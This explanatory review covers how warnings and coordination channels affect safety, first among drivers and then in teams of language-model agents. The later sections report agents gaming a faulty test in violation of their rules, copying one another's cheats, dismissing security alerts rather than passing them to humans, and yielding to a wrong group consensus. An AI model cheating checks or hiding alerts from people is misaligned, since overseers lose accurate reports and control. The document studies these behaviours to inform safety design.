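Unwarned members have a higher threshold for switching to careful driving than non-members, so as the road gets more dangerous, they keep driving recklessly after non-members have switched. The members aren't making a mistake, because the road is safer on average when no warning comes. But each driver considers only their own losses, not the risk they add for others.

### More members, more accidents

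*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* works through an example with r = 3.35, p(d) = 0.05 + 0.20√d and q = 0.9√y. Non-members start driving carefully when the probability of an accident reaches 1/4.35, or about 0.230. The table applies the paper's formulas to three fixed policies, which warn members about 5%, 35% or all of the accidents the channel detects.

| Adoption rate | 5% shown | 35% shown | All shown |
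| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 50% | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 80% | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 85% | 0.233 | 0.230 | 0.227 |
| 90% | 0.238 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| 100% | 0.238 | 0.235 | 0.212 |

Over most of the range, warnings don't lower the accident probability because non-members offset them by driving recklessly more often. With no channel, 81% of drivers are reckless, which puts the accident probability at 0.230, where drivers do equally well by being careful or reckless. If warnings made the road safer, more non-members would find recklessness worthwhile, until the probability returned to 0.230. At 50% adoption with all detected accidents shown, 39% of drivers are reckless when there is a warning and 89% when there isn't.

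With 5% shown, the offsetting works in the other direction. Unwarned members are all reckless, but as adoption grows, more non-members drive carefully, which keeps the accident probability at 0.230. At 80% adoption, the reckless drivers are the 80% who are members and another 2% who are not. At about 82%, no reckless non-members remain, so each additional member replaces a careful driver with one who is careful only when warned. The accident probability then rises, reaching 0.233 at 85% adoption. Above 90%, a few unwarned members also begin to drive carefully, and the probability almost levels off.

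An increase of 0.003 is only about 1% of the risk. Gould and Brown give an example with a larger effect, where adoption is 90% and r = 3. The accident probability is 0.25 if members see no warnings. It rises to about 0.34 as the share of detected accidents they are warned about rises to 43%, then falls to 0.30 when they are warned about all of them, which is still more dangerous than no warnings.

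### The correction

Gould and Brown calculated accident risk by first averaging the number of reckless drivers over times with and without a warning, and then applying p to the average. *Adverse Effects* points out that drivers are never on the road in that average state. On a given day, either members have seen a warning or they haven't. The corrected model therefore applies p to each state and then averages the two risks:

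P = (1 − kP) × p(reckless drivers without a warning) + kP × p(reckless drivers with one),

where kP is the probability that members see a warning.

The order matters only if p is a curve, as in the example, where the first reckless drivers add far more risk than the last. With full adoption and all detected accidents shown, every driver is reckless unless warned. The accident probability is 0.230 without warnings, 0.228 with warnings under the original method, and 0.212 under the corrected one. The correction therefore makes the benefit of warnings about eleven times as large. In the 5% case at 85% adoption, it lowers the accident probability only from 0.2335 to 0.2326, so the probability still rises with adoption.

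Most of Gould and Brown's examples of harm use straight lines, so the correction doesn't change those examples. It also doesn't change their conclusion that the best policy for preventing accidents is always to show members either every detected accident or none.

### What the best policy demands

*Adverse Effects* proves two theorems about the corrected model. Under a fixed signalling policy, a higher adoption rate can raise the accident probability, but only where all non-members are already driving carefully, as they are above 82% in the example. If the designer instead chooses the best signalling probability at each adoption rate, more adoption never makes accidents more likely.

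The second result follows from comparing the two extremes. If members see no warnings, the radios have no effect, so the accident probability is the same at every adoption rate. Showing every detected accident is safer than this only when all drivers are reckless unless warned. Adding members can then only help, because more of the reckless drivers respond to warnings. The designer chooses whichever extreme is safer, so accidents do not become more likely as adoption grows.

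In the example, one such policy shows no warnings below about 79% adoption and every warning above it. Below 79%, however, always sending warnings does equally well, as the last column of the table shows. The policy shows none there only because the paper breaks ties in favour of showing nothing. The example is therefore an argument against showing a small fraction of warnings when adoption is nearly complete, but it gives no reason to withhold warnings when adoption is low.

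In other cases, withholding warnings does prevent accidents. In one of Gould and Brown's examples, 70% of drivers are members, r is 20, and the accident probability is 0.1 even if everyone is careful. That is well above the threshold of 1/21, so without warnings everyone drives carefully. If members are warned of every detected accident, some of them drive recklessly when no warning comes. They make up only 2.6% of all drivers, but they raise the accident probability from 0.100 to 0.119.

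Warnings can reduce accidents in this model only if r is less than (1 − p(0)) / p(1), which is 3.8 in the paper's example. Roughly, accidents must be minor or rare enough that people would drive recklessly even if everyone else did. If the danger already makes people careful, warnings can only lead them to relax.

To apply the best policy, the designer would need to know the local adoption rate, the detection rate, how drivers weigh delay against danger, and how accident risk depends on their behaviour. Nobody has measured most of these quantities, and a policy tuned to a city with 85% adoption could be wrong for a town with a different rate. The policy would also have to change at the right moment in every car.

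### Is it defensible to withhold a true warning?

Suppose car B is approaching the fallen tree beyond the bend, and a carmaker's server has a report of the tree. Withholding the warning would expose B's driver to a known danger to keep other drivers alert on other days. The argument for withholding it is that this could prevent more accidents in total, as in the case where the probability rises from 0.100 to 0.119.

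That argument holds only if the carmaker is open about withholding warnings, because drivers stay careful only if they know that no warnings will come. If the carmaker in that case secretly withheld its warnings and members went on driving as if they would receive them, the accident probability would be about 0.121. This is higher than under either honest policy, because members would still drive less carefully when they saw no warning, but would not be warned when there was an accident.

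Gould and Brown also find that the policy with the fewest accidents can differ from the one with the lowest total cost to drivers. In the same case, showing all warnings lowers the average cost from 0.900 to 0.881 while making accidents more frequent. This measure of cost is strange because more accidents can lower it for some drivers. Non-members receive no warnings and drive as carefully as before, but their cost also falls. It falls only because accidents are more frequent, so their caution is wasted less often. The model assigns no cost to a careful driver when an accident happens, and none to the people in the original crash. Including those costs could easily make the policy with fewer accidents the better one.

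Withholding true warnings is hard to defend on present evidence. It directly harms a driver who isn't told about a tree in the road, while its benefit depends on quantities that nobody knows. There are also less drastic ways to keep drivers alert, such as telling them how few hazards the channel covers. The case for withholding would be stronger if a road authority had measured an increase in accidents after warnings began and could announce that it was switching them off.

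Suppressing doubtful warnings differs from suppressing reliable ones because drivers may ignore doubtful warnings anyway. *Information Design for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communication* (Gould and Brown, 2022) adds false alarms to the original model. A warned driver then takes care only if the chance that the warning is true exceeds 1 / (1 + r). At r = 3.35, this threshold is 23%, so a driver would ignore alerts as unreliable as Ann Arbor's for stopped vehicles, only 10% of which were correct.

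False alarms can also leave drivers worse off when they do respond to warnings. In one example with 40% adoption and many false alarms, showing every warning raises the average cost to drivers from 0.600 to about 0.626, because members too often slow down unnecessarily. Better detectors would not remove the main problem, because Gould and Brown show that warnings can increase accidents even when every one is true.

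### When informed drivers end up worse off

Giving drivers more information can also lengthen their journeys through congestion. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) studies drivers who know different parts of a road network, for example because only some use a navigation app. Each driver takes the quickest route they know, and each road gets slower as more people use it. The informational Braess paradox occurs when a group of drivers learns about additional roads and, once traffic has settled again, has longer journeys than before. It is named after the older Braess paradox, in which building a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

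In one example, a group of drivers learns of a road that a second group already uses. Drivers in the first group move onto it and slow it down, so the second group switches to another road, which the first group also depends on. Travel time rises from 2.5 to 2.75 for both groups, or 10%. A single driver in the first group who went back to the old route would do no better if everyone else stayed put.

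Acemoglu and colleagues prove exactly which road networks are immune to the paradox, however much traffic there is and however quickly it slows each road. These networks consist of one or more sections placed end to end, and every route through a section includes at least one road that no other route through it uses. For example, a choice between three separate bridges followed by a choice between two separate tunnels would qualify. Few real networks meet this condition. The theorem shows only that every other network has some combination of traffic and delays that would cause the paradox, not how often navigation apps cause it.

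In the Braess paradox, the informed drivers themselves lose time, so they may notice that their navigation apps are lengthening their journeys. In the hazard-warning game, however, a warning helps the driver who receives it, and the harm comes from how members drive when they receive none. A single member would therefore have no reason to switch the warnings off, even when everyone would be safer if all members did.

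### Do drivers relax when they expect a warning?

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risks when they feel better protected. The hazard-warning game assumes a specific form of it, in which drivers work out how reliable the warnings are and drive less carefully by a corresponding amount when none comes.

The closest evidence is Reinmueller's doctoral thesis on adaptive forward-collision warnings, which give more support when the driver is distracted. Drivers generally accepted the system, and it had the potential to reduce the harm from distraction. But drivers who knew explicitly how it worked adapted to it in ways that harmed their driving. They performed worse and drove less safely when the system failed to give the strong support they expected. Even expecting to use the system could make their driving worse.

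This supports the idea that people rely on warnings they have not yet received, and that understanding the system can increase this reliance. It is less clear whether they rely on the warnings by the right amount. At 4% adoption, a driver might receive warnings of only 4% of accidents. If the accident probability is 23%, seeing no warning should lower a driver's estimate to 22.3%, which hardly justifies driving differently. A driver who believes the car detects most hazards would relax far more. Early in adoption, misplaced trust may therefore be a bigger danger than the rational inference in the model.

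Naujoks and Totzke (2014), in *Behavioral adaptation caused by predictive warning systems*, studied warnings about the tail of a traffic jam ahead, sent over a vehicle radio network. The warnings affected how fast drivers went, how closely they followed other cars and how much they did other things at the wheel. These effects depended on the driver's age and on traffic conditions. A model with one kind of driver and two ways of driving can't reproduce such differences, and a policy that works for the average driver may be wrong for older or younger ones.

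Drivers' responses to weather alerts in Wyoming give some support to the assumption about warned members. The assumption about non-members is much weaker. In the model, they sense small changes in the accident probability and adjust their driving until the warnings have no benefit. But accidents are so rare that a driver without a radio could hardly notice a 1% change. If non-members drive as they did before, warnings would reduce accidents at adoption rates where the model predicts no effect. However, they also wouldn't drive more carefully to make up for members who relax, so the harm could begin well before 82% adoption.

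### Robot cars and taking turns

Drivers also coordinate by making concessions, and assistance can change this too. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) recruited 300 people online to drive small robot cars remotely in pairs. The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road. A driver could leave the road to let the other past, but this cut the car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and each driver could earn up to $1.50 a round by reaching the far end quickly.

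This is the game of chicken. Suppose a driver gets 10 for a clear run and 7 for giving way. If both give way, each gets 7, and if neither does, they crash and get nothing. Taking turns is better, at an average of 8.5 each, but the driver who gives way first has to trust the other to do so next time.

Some cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before a collision and left the driver to decide what to do next. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver hadn't. With automatic steering, two drivers who both keep going straight no longer crash. If the automatic swerve reduces each driver's payoff by the same 3, each gets 7, so a driver gains nothing by giving way. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!".

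The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of a pattern of taking turns. There were 15 pairs in each condition.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which exactly one driver gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, while automatic steering cut it to 4.7%. Drivers with automatic steering sent a message only 15.3% of the time, compared with 42.3% for drivers without assistance. They also approached each other faster and often drove past before the other driver could see the message. Being able to send messages therefore does little to help drivers coordinate when they no longer feel a need to.

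Automatic steering also reduced collisions and got people to the end of the road 2.5 seconds sooner on average. With messages available, earnings rose from $0.56 to $0.65 a round. These pairs therefore drove more safely and quickly despite losing reciprocity. The loss would matter more if the assistance stopped working or the other car didn't have it.

Shirado and colleagues tested the first possibility by switching automatic steering off after five rounds in 15 more pairs and telling the drivers. The drivers did not give way significantly more often in the last five rounds. When the researchers switched it on halfway, drivers adapted quickly. The contrast suggests that people lose the habit of cooperating faster than they build it, but five rounds is a short time, and a test with so few pairs could have missed a modest recovery.

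*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that compared physical robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs of people. Drivers communicated and reciprocated more in the physical setting, but automatic steering made them more self-interested, and this effect outweighed that of realism. Drivers may therefore be more courteous on real roads than on a screen, but automation may still make them less so.

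These experiments support the general claim that protection changes how people treat other drivers. They don't test the hazard-warning game, because steering assistance changes what happens in a conflict, whereas a warning changes only what a driver knows. The 2023 experiment also had no mixed pairs, since both drivers in each pair had the same assistance and knew it. The payoffs suggest that in a mixed pair, a driver without assistance who knows the other car will swerve by itself could safely keep going straight, while one who doesn't know this would have to give way or risk a crash. The outcome would therefore depend on whether drivers without assistance can tell which cars have it.

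## Warnings, norms and responsibility in teams of AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model reads text and chooses actions, such as editing a file, running a program or sending a message. Its coordination channel is therefore usually text that several agents can read. This may be a message board, a shared memory, a protocol that fixes the format of requests and replies, or a set of safety instructions that a developer gives to every agent. When a company combines agents from different makers, some may have no access to the message board, and older versions may lack the latest instructions. An agent can seldom tell what the agents around it have read.

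An agent can be a member of one channel and a non-member of another, for example if it has the safety instructions but can't read the chat. Non-members may also work on the same files as members, so they can see and copy what members do without receiving the messages about it.

No published experiment appears to have varied the proportion of language-model agents with access to a channel and measured how safely the group behaved. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from teams where every agent has the channel or none does, from single agents that do or don't receive a message, and from populations where agents copy each other.

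### One agent with and without a message

In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, the receiving agent must decide whether to carry out an operation, such as a payment, that may need prior approval. It can act immediately, check for the approval before acting, or do nothing. Each task has one version in which the approval exists and one in which it is missing, and acting immediately breaks the rules when it is missing. The receiving agent gets either a recommendation already written by another agent, a neutral message in the same format, or no message.

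In teams of four, agents broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with no message. The effect depended strongly on whether the message recommended checking first or acting at once. In a second set of tasks, where the agent needed information from the message to make the check, delivering the message raised the share of tasks completed safely by 74 percentage points compared with hiding it.

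An agent off the channel was therefore safer when it could check for itself, and much worse off when it couldn't. Some of that safety came from getting less done, because agents without the message also completed fewer of the harmless tasks. The tasks were designed to create both situations, so the percentages don't show how often messages do harm in ordinary use. But the results still matter when an agent decides whether to leave a problem to a teammate, because a teammate that acts on a message helps only if the message is right.

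### A team that was less careful than one agent

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine at writing a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested each program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents were told to write a program that catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

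No program can do both with these patients, because the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100. A program that stays within the budget therefore misses at least half of the cases. The safety score is the share of cases the program catches.

In the basic team, a project manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmer agents. All nine ran on the same model and shared a set of files, but they couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, the basic team scored about 59 points below the single agent.

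The researchers then tested three variations of the team. In one, all nine agents got a group chat. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing the work. In the third, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. The table shows how many more points each version scored than the basic team.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
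| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The group chat is the closest thing to a test of adding a coordination channel, because the team went from having no direct messages to having a channel everyone could use. It closed most of the gap for Mythos Preview and less than half for Opus 4.7, but didn't help Opus 4.6 at all. A shared channel evidently isn't enough to settle who should deal with a problem.

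Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for overall safety didn't reliably help, because it leaves the volunteer's dilemma in place: each programmer can still expect another to act. Only combining a safety lead with a safety document worked reliably across the models.

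However, a higher score isn't always better. A program that treats everyone catches every case but costs four times the budget. With the document and the lead, Mythos Preview's team scored 25 points above the single agent, and its extra caution also cost money. The researchers aimed to match the single agent's behaviour, not to get the highest possible score.

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers used a language model to check the record of each run for three behaviours: whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it fail patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points above basic teams. Adjusting for these behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they statistically account for 84% of the gap.

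This doesn't prove that they caused 84% of it, because the researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed what the agents then did. With testing and fixing held constant, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 17.6 points lower than others. Discovering a failure doesn't make a program worse, so agents probably find failures mostly in programs that are already bad. Testing and fixing may also partly result from how the work was going.

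The safety document seems to work differently. It didn't lead agents to test more or find more failures, and the three behaviours explain only 6% of its benefit. The researchers infer that it made each programmer more cautious within their own part, which would explain why it adds to the benefit of a safety lead.

The results were less clear when the agents built a program to recommend news articles. The program had to choose 50 of 90 articles, half of them misinformation, and attract many views while recommending almost no misinformation. The popular articles were mostly false, so these aims also conflicted. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So an operator can't use a team's result on one task to predict how the team will do on another.

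Testing, discovering and fixing harm explained only 16% of the gap on this task, and this share could be due to chance. Agents in the basic teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so they rarely knew of a harm they could ignore. The safety lead alone raised the average score by 1.5 points, while the lead and document together raised it by 8.5, about two thirds of the gap.

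In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for dubious requests such as getting around sanctions. Another model rated the proposals from Opus 4.1's teams as less ethical than those from a single agent. The difference was smaller for most of the other models. When an ethics lead from outside the chain of command was added to Opus 4.1's teams, their proposals were rated more ethical than the single agent's.

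All of these agents were versions of Claude, and every agent in a team had the same access to the chat or document. In a mixed team, a document can influence only the agents that read it, whereas a safety lead who may change any file can also repair the work of an agent that never saw the document. A lead should therefore lose less of its value than a document does when few agents use the channel, though nobody has tested this. The lead also needs explicit authority to change others' files, because an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited can easily take a conflicting action.

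### Bystanders and conformity

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from experiments that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968. Students in separate rooms were talking over an intercom when one of them seemed to have a seizure. The more other listeners a student believed there were, the less likely that student was to go for help. Much like drivers who receive a broadcast warning, the students knew that others might have heard, but they couldn't find out whether anyone had acted.

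In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) looked for a bystander effect in language models. They ran 22,500 trials with three models on three sets of problems. In each trial, the model worked alone, but its prompt described up to five other AI agents that supported a wrong answer.

With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems, from 100% to 23% on another and from 98% to 9% on the third. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not yield on any of the three sets, no matter how many peers there were.

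The models that yielded had often worked out the right answer. In one condition with two peers, the reasoning was sound in 68% of trials but the final answer was right in only 23%. The peers' order and model family also mattered. In one case, swapping the order in which the prompt listed two peers raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. Peers from the model's own family did more damage than peers from a mix of families.

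Despite its title, the study mainly measures conformity to a wrong consensus. A test for a bystander effect would give an agent a true warning, vary how many others it believed had received the same warning, and count how often it acted. In this study, imaginary peers instead recommend a wrong answer, which the model should reject. Shehata and Li also report some failures in which the model neither adopts the wrong answer nor does the work, which look more like bystander behavior. But they treat conformity and diffusion of responsibility as a single pressure, so their results can't separate the two.

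Conformity makes agents less useful as backups for one another, because agents that tend to adopt the same wrong answer from a message board can fail together. An agent that can't read the board may lack useful information, but wrong answers posted there can't mislead it. Such an agent, or a model that doesn't yield to the majority, is therefore a better check on the group than another agent that follows the majority.

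### Conventions without announcements

Norms can pass between members and non-members through behaviour alone, since an agent can see what its partners do and copy it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. At each step, two agents picked at random from 24 each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger population.

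With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Nobody had announced a rule, so an agent with no access to shared instructions could learn the convention by playing. In a version with only two letters, different populations tended to settle on the same letter, even when the agents showed no preference at first.

The researchers then took populations with an established convention and added committed agents, which used the alternative whatever their partners did. With one model, a single committed agent in a population of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn a convention, while another model required 67%. More committed agents were needed when the established convention was the letter that the population favoured anyway.

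An older agent that can't receive a new rule would keep doing what it did before, much like one of these committed agents. Whether a few such agents can undo a norm may therefore depend on the model and the norm as much as on the adoption rate. The letters were equally good, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would give up a safe practice as easily as an arbitrary one.

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied a higher-stakes choice, in which twelve agents decided whether to pass a security alert to a human or dismiss it. These agents too played in pairs, and their instructions rewarded them for matching their partners. An agent working alone dismissed two of the alerts at rates 4 percentage points apart. In a group, the gap was 28 points, and the alert dismissed less often by the lone agent was now dismissed more often. Testing agents one at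 a time would have missed this difference.

When two of the twelve agents always dismissed one of these alerts, the others dismissed it with an average probability of 61%. With five such agents, the average was 68%. The influence grew gradually, and after the researchers removed or replaced the committed agents, the average returned close to its earlier level. This may be because an alert contains evidence that leads agents back to their original judgement, whereas they have no reason to prefer one letter to another. But the experiment used a single small model, so a more capable one might respond differently.

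Letting honest agents read each other's reasons removed nearly all of the committed agents' influence for one alert. For the other alert, it reduced their influence but also made agents dismiss the alert more often when no committed agents were present. The group then reached a lasting majority for dismissal sooner than when the reasons were hidden.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a norm stated in the agents' instructions. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They could submit honest code that failed or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which Vaid counted as cheating. The study includes 17 experiments and about 20,000 agents.

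In the largest experiment, each network had 256 agents, and each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of those with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

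That comparison alone can't prove that the neighbours were the cause, but Vaid's controlled experiments support that explanation. In one, Vaid added a single cheat, labelled as accepted by the system, to a shared record of teammates' work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for one model, from 9% to 86% for a second and from 17% to 58% for a third. Many agents using the first model cheated even without an example, probably because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

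Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule despite the planted cheater. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists cheating in one setting may not do so in another.

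Catching a cheat didn't undo its influence, since a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too.

The habit could also carry over to new work. Agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents may therefore remove much of a bad norm, although it would presumably also remove good habits learned in the conversation.

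### Do good norms spread as readily?

Honest behaviour didn't spread by example in Vaid's experiments. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% of them cheated, while none of those with an empty record did. To an observer, the honest agents had failed, while the agents that cheated had working code. In the naming game, by contrast, following the convention visibly succeeded, and the convention took over. A good norm probably spreads well by observation when agents can see that following it succeeds, and poorly when its benefit is preventing harm.

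Explicit warnings did help. When the honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test and the rule, cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In a smaller test with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An agent that sees a teammate's warning on the board shouldn't assume that its own would be redundant, because a second message takes little effort and here stopped most of the remaining cheating.

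Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat. Despite a warning, 82% of agents then cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Noting in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then. Agents also need a way to act on what they find. Vaid describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the group but had no means of stopping it.

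In a mixed team, non-members can often read the shared code through which a cheat spreads, but they can't read the chat that carries the warning. If half the agents in one of Vaid's networks could read the warnings, a simple average of the two results would put cheating at 21%. The true figure could be higher, because the uninformed half would keep producing cheats for members to copy, or lower, because members would give non-members fewer cheats to copy. One remedy is to put the warning in the shared code, but it has to be prominent. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating instead of 81.

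### Protecting only some of the agents

Developers can also give some agents a defence that others lack, such as a filter for harmful instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in groups of language-model agents, concludes that blocking one route doesn't protect the whole system while another stays open. Suppose a harmful instruction can reach the payment agent through any of three other agents, each of which independently has the same probability of having a filter. The chance that all three routes are closed is the cube of that probability, so it is 12.5% at 50% adoption and 73% at 90%.

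A single filter on the payment agent would cover all three routes. *MAS-Shield* (2025) similarly proposes a defence that allocates protection according to how critical each agent is. It also addresses the weakness of relying on one guard, which uses few resources but leaves no backup if it fails. A committee of guards is safer but uses more, so the design runs heavier checks only when something looks suspicious.

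Defences also make agents less willing to cooperate. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a "multi-agent security tax", the loss of efficiency and performance that comes with stronger controls. Ignoring every message stops an agent from passing on harmful instructions but also from receiving genuine warnings. In *SwarmSafe-Delta*, hiding messages nearly eliminated rule-breaking in one set of tasks but made the other set much harder to complete safely.

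A developer can avoid relying on each agent's own defences by checking actions just before they take effect. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *OpenAgentFlow*. It covers agents from any maker without changing them, as long as their actions pass through it. On a public set of test cases, it caught 96.6% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 2.0% of safe ones. At that rate, if wrong interventions were independent, a harmless task of 50 actions would have only a 37% chance of finishing without one.

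*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) tested five rules for the consequences agents face, using seven populations of models and nearly 34,000 games, and found that the safest rule for one population could be the least safe for another. A developer who has tested a rule only on the newest agents therefore can't assume it will be safe when older ones are present.

### Partners without a shared protocol

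An agent may be able to work safely with a stranger even without common rules. In 2010, the computer scientist Peter Stone and colleagues set out the problem of ad hoc teamwork, which is to build an agent that can cooperate with unfamiliar partners without having agreed on a method beforehand. A common approach is to train the agent with many kinds of partner. The agent then watches what a new partner does, estimates which kind it most resembles, and adapts its behaviour.

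Suppose an agent thinks a new partner is equally likely to be careful or careless about checking its own work. A careful partner delivers a faulty part 10% of the time and a careless one 40%. After two faulty parts in a row, the probability that the partner is careless is 94%, so the agent should start testing the partner's parts. This requires no messages, but the agent learns only after the partner has made mistakes. The method suits software that the agent can test before anyone uses it, but not a task in which the first mistake does serious harm.

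Language-model agents have an advantage over cars with incompatible radios, because nearly all of them can read ordinary text. But text is slow, and some developers have trained agents to exchange the numbers that a model computes internally. In *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents send their reasoning as numbers and their conclusions in words, so agents that use only text can still follow the conclusions.

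Mou and colleagues tested groups that mixed the two kinds of agent in different proportions. As the share of HyLaT agents grew, the groups produced less text and answered more questions correctly. The gain in accuracy may come more from training than from the protocol, since the HyLaT agents were trained on similar questions. Agents that had the same training but used only text did slightly better overall. The experiment did not measure safety.

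Results from HyLaT also suggest that agents depend on practice with partners. Agents that had trained only on their own averaged 44% accuracy, and 22% of their replies were malformed. Agents that had also trained together averaged 58% accuracy. Mou and colleagues attribute the first group's problems to an inability to process a kind of message they had never received. Even in a successful mixed group, text-only agents see a conclusion without the reasoning behind it, which makes a partner's mistake harder to catch.

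A designer can keep a robot's most important protection independent of messages. In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026) trained simulated flying and ground robots that exchange messages to find targets. Before each movement, a separate filter calculates everywhere a neighbour could be a moment later, given its top speed. If the planned movement could lead to a collision, the filter scales it down. The filter needs only the neighbour's position and top speed, so a robot can keep clear of its neighbour without receiving a message from it. Software agents have no built-in limit like a top speed, so their designer has to impose one, for example by restricting which files an unfamiliar partner can change.
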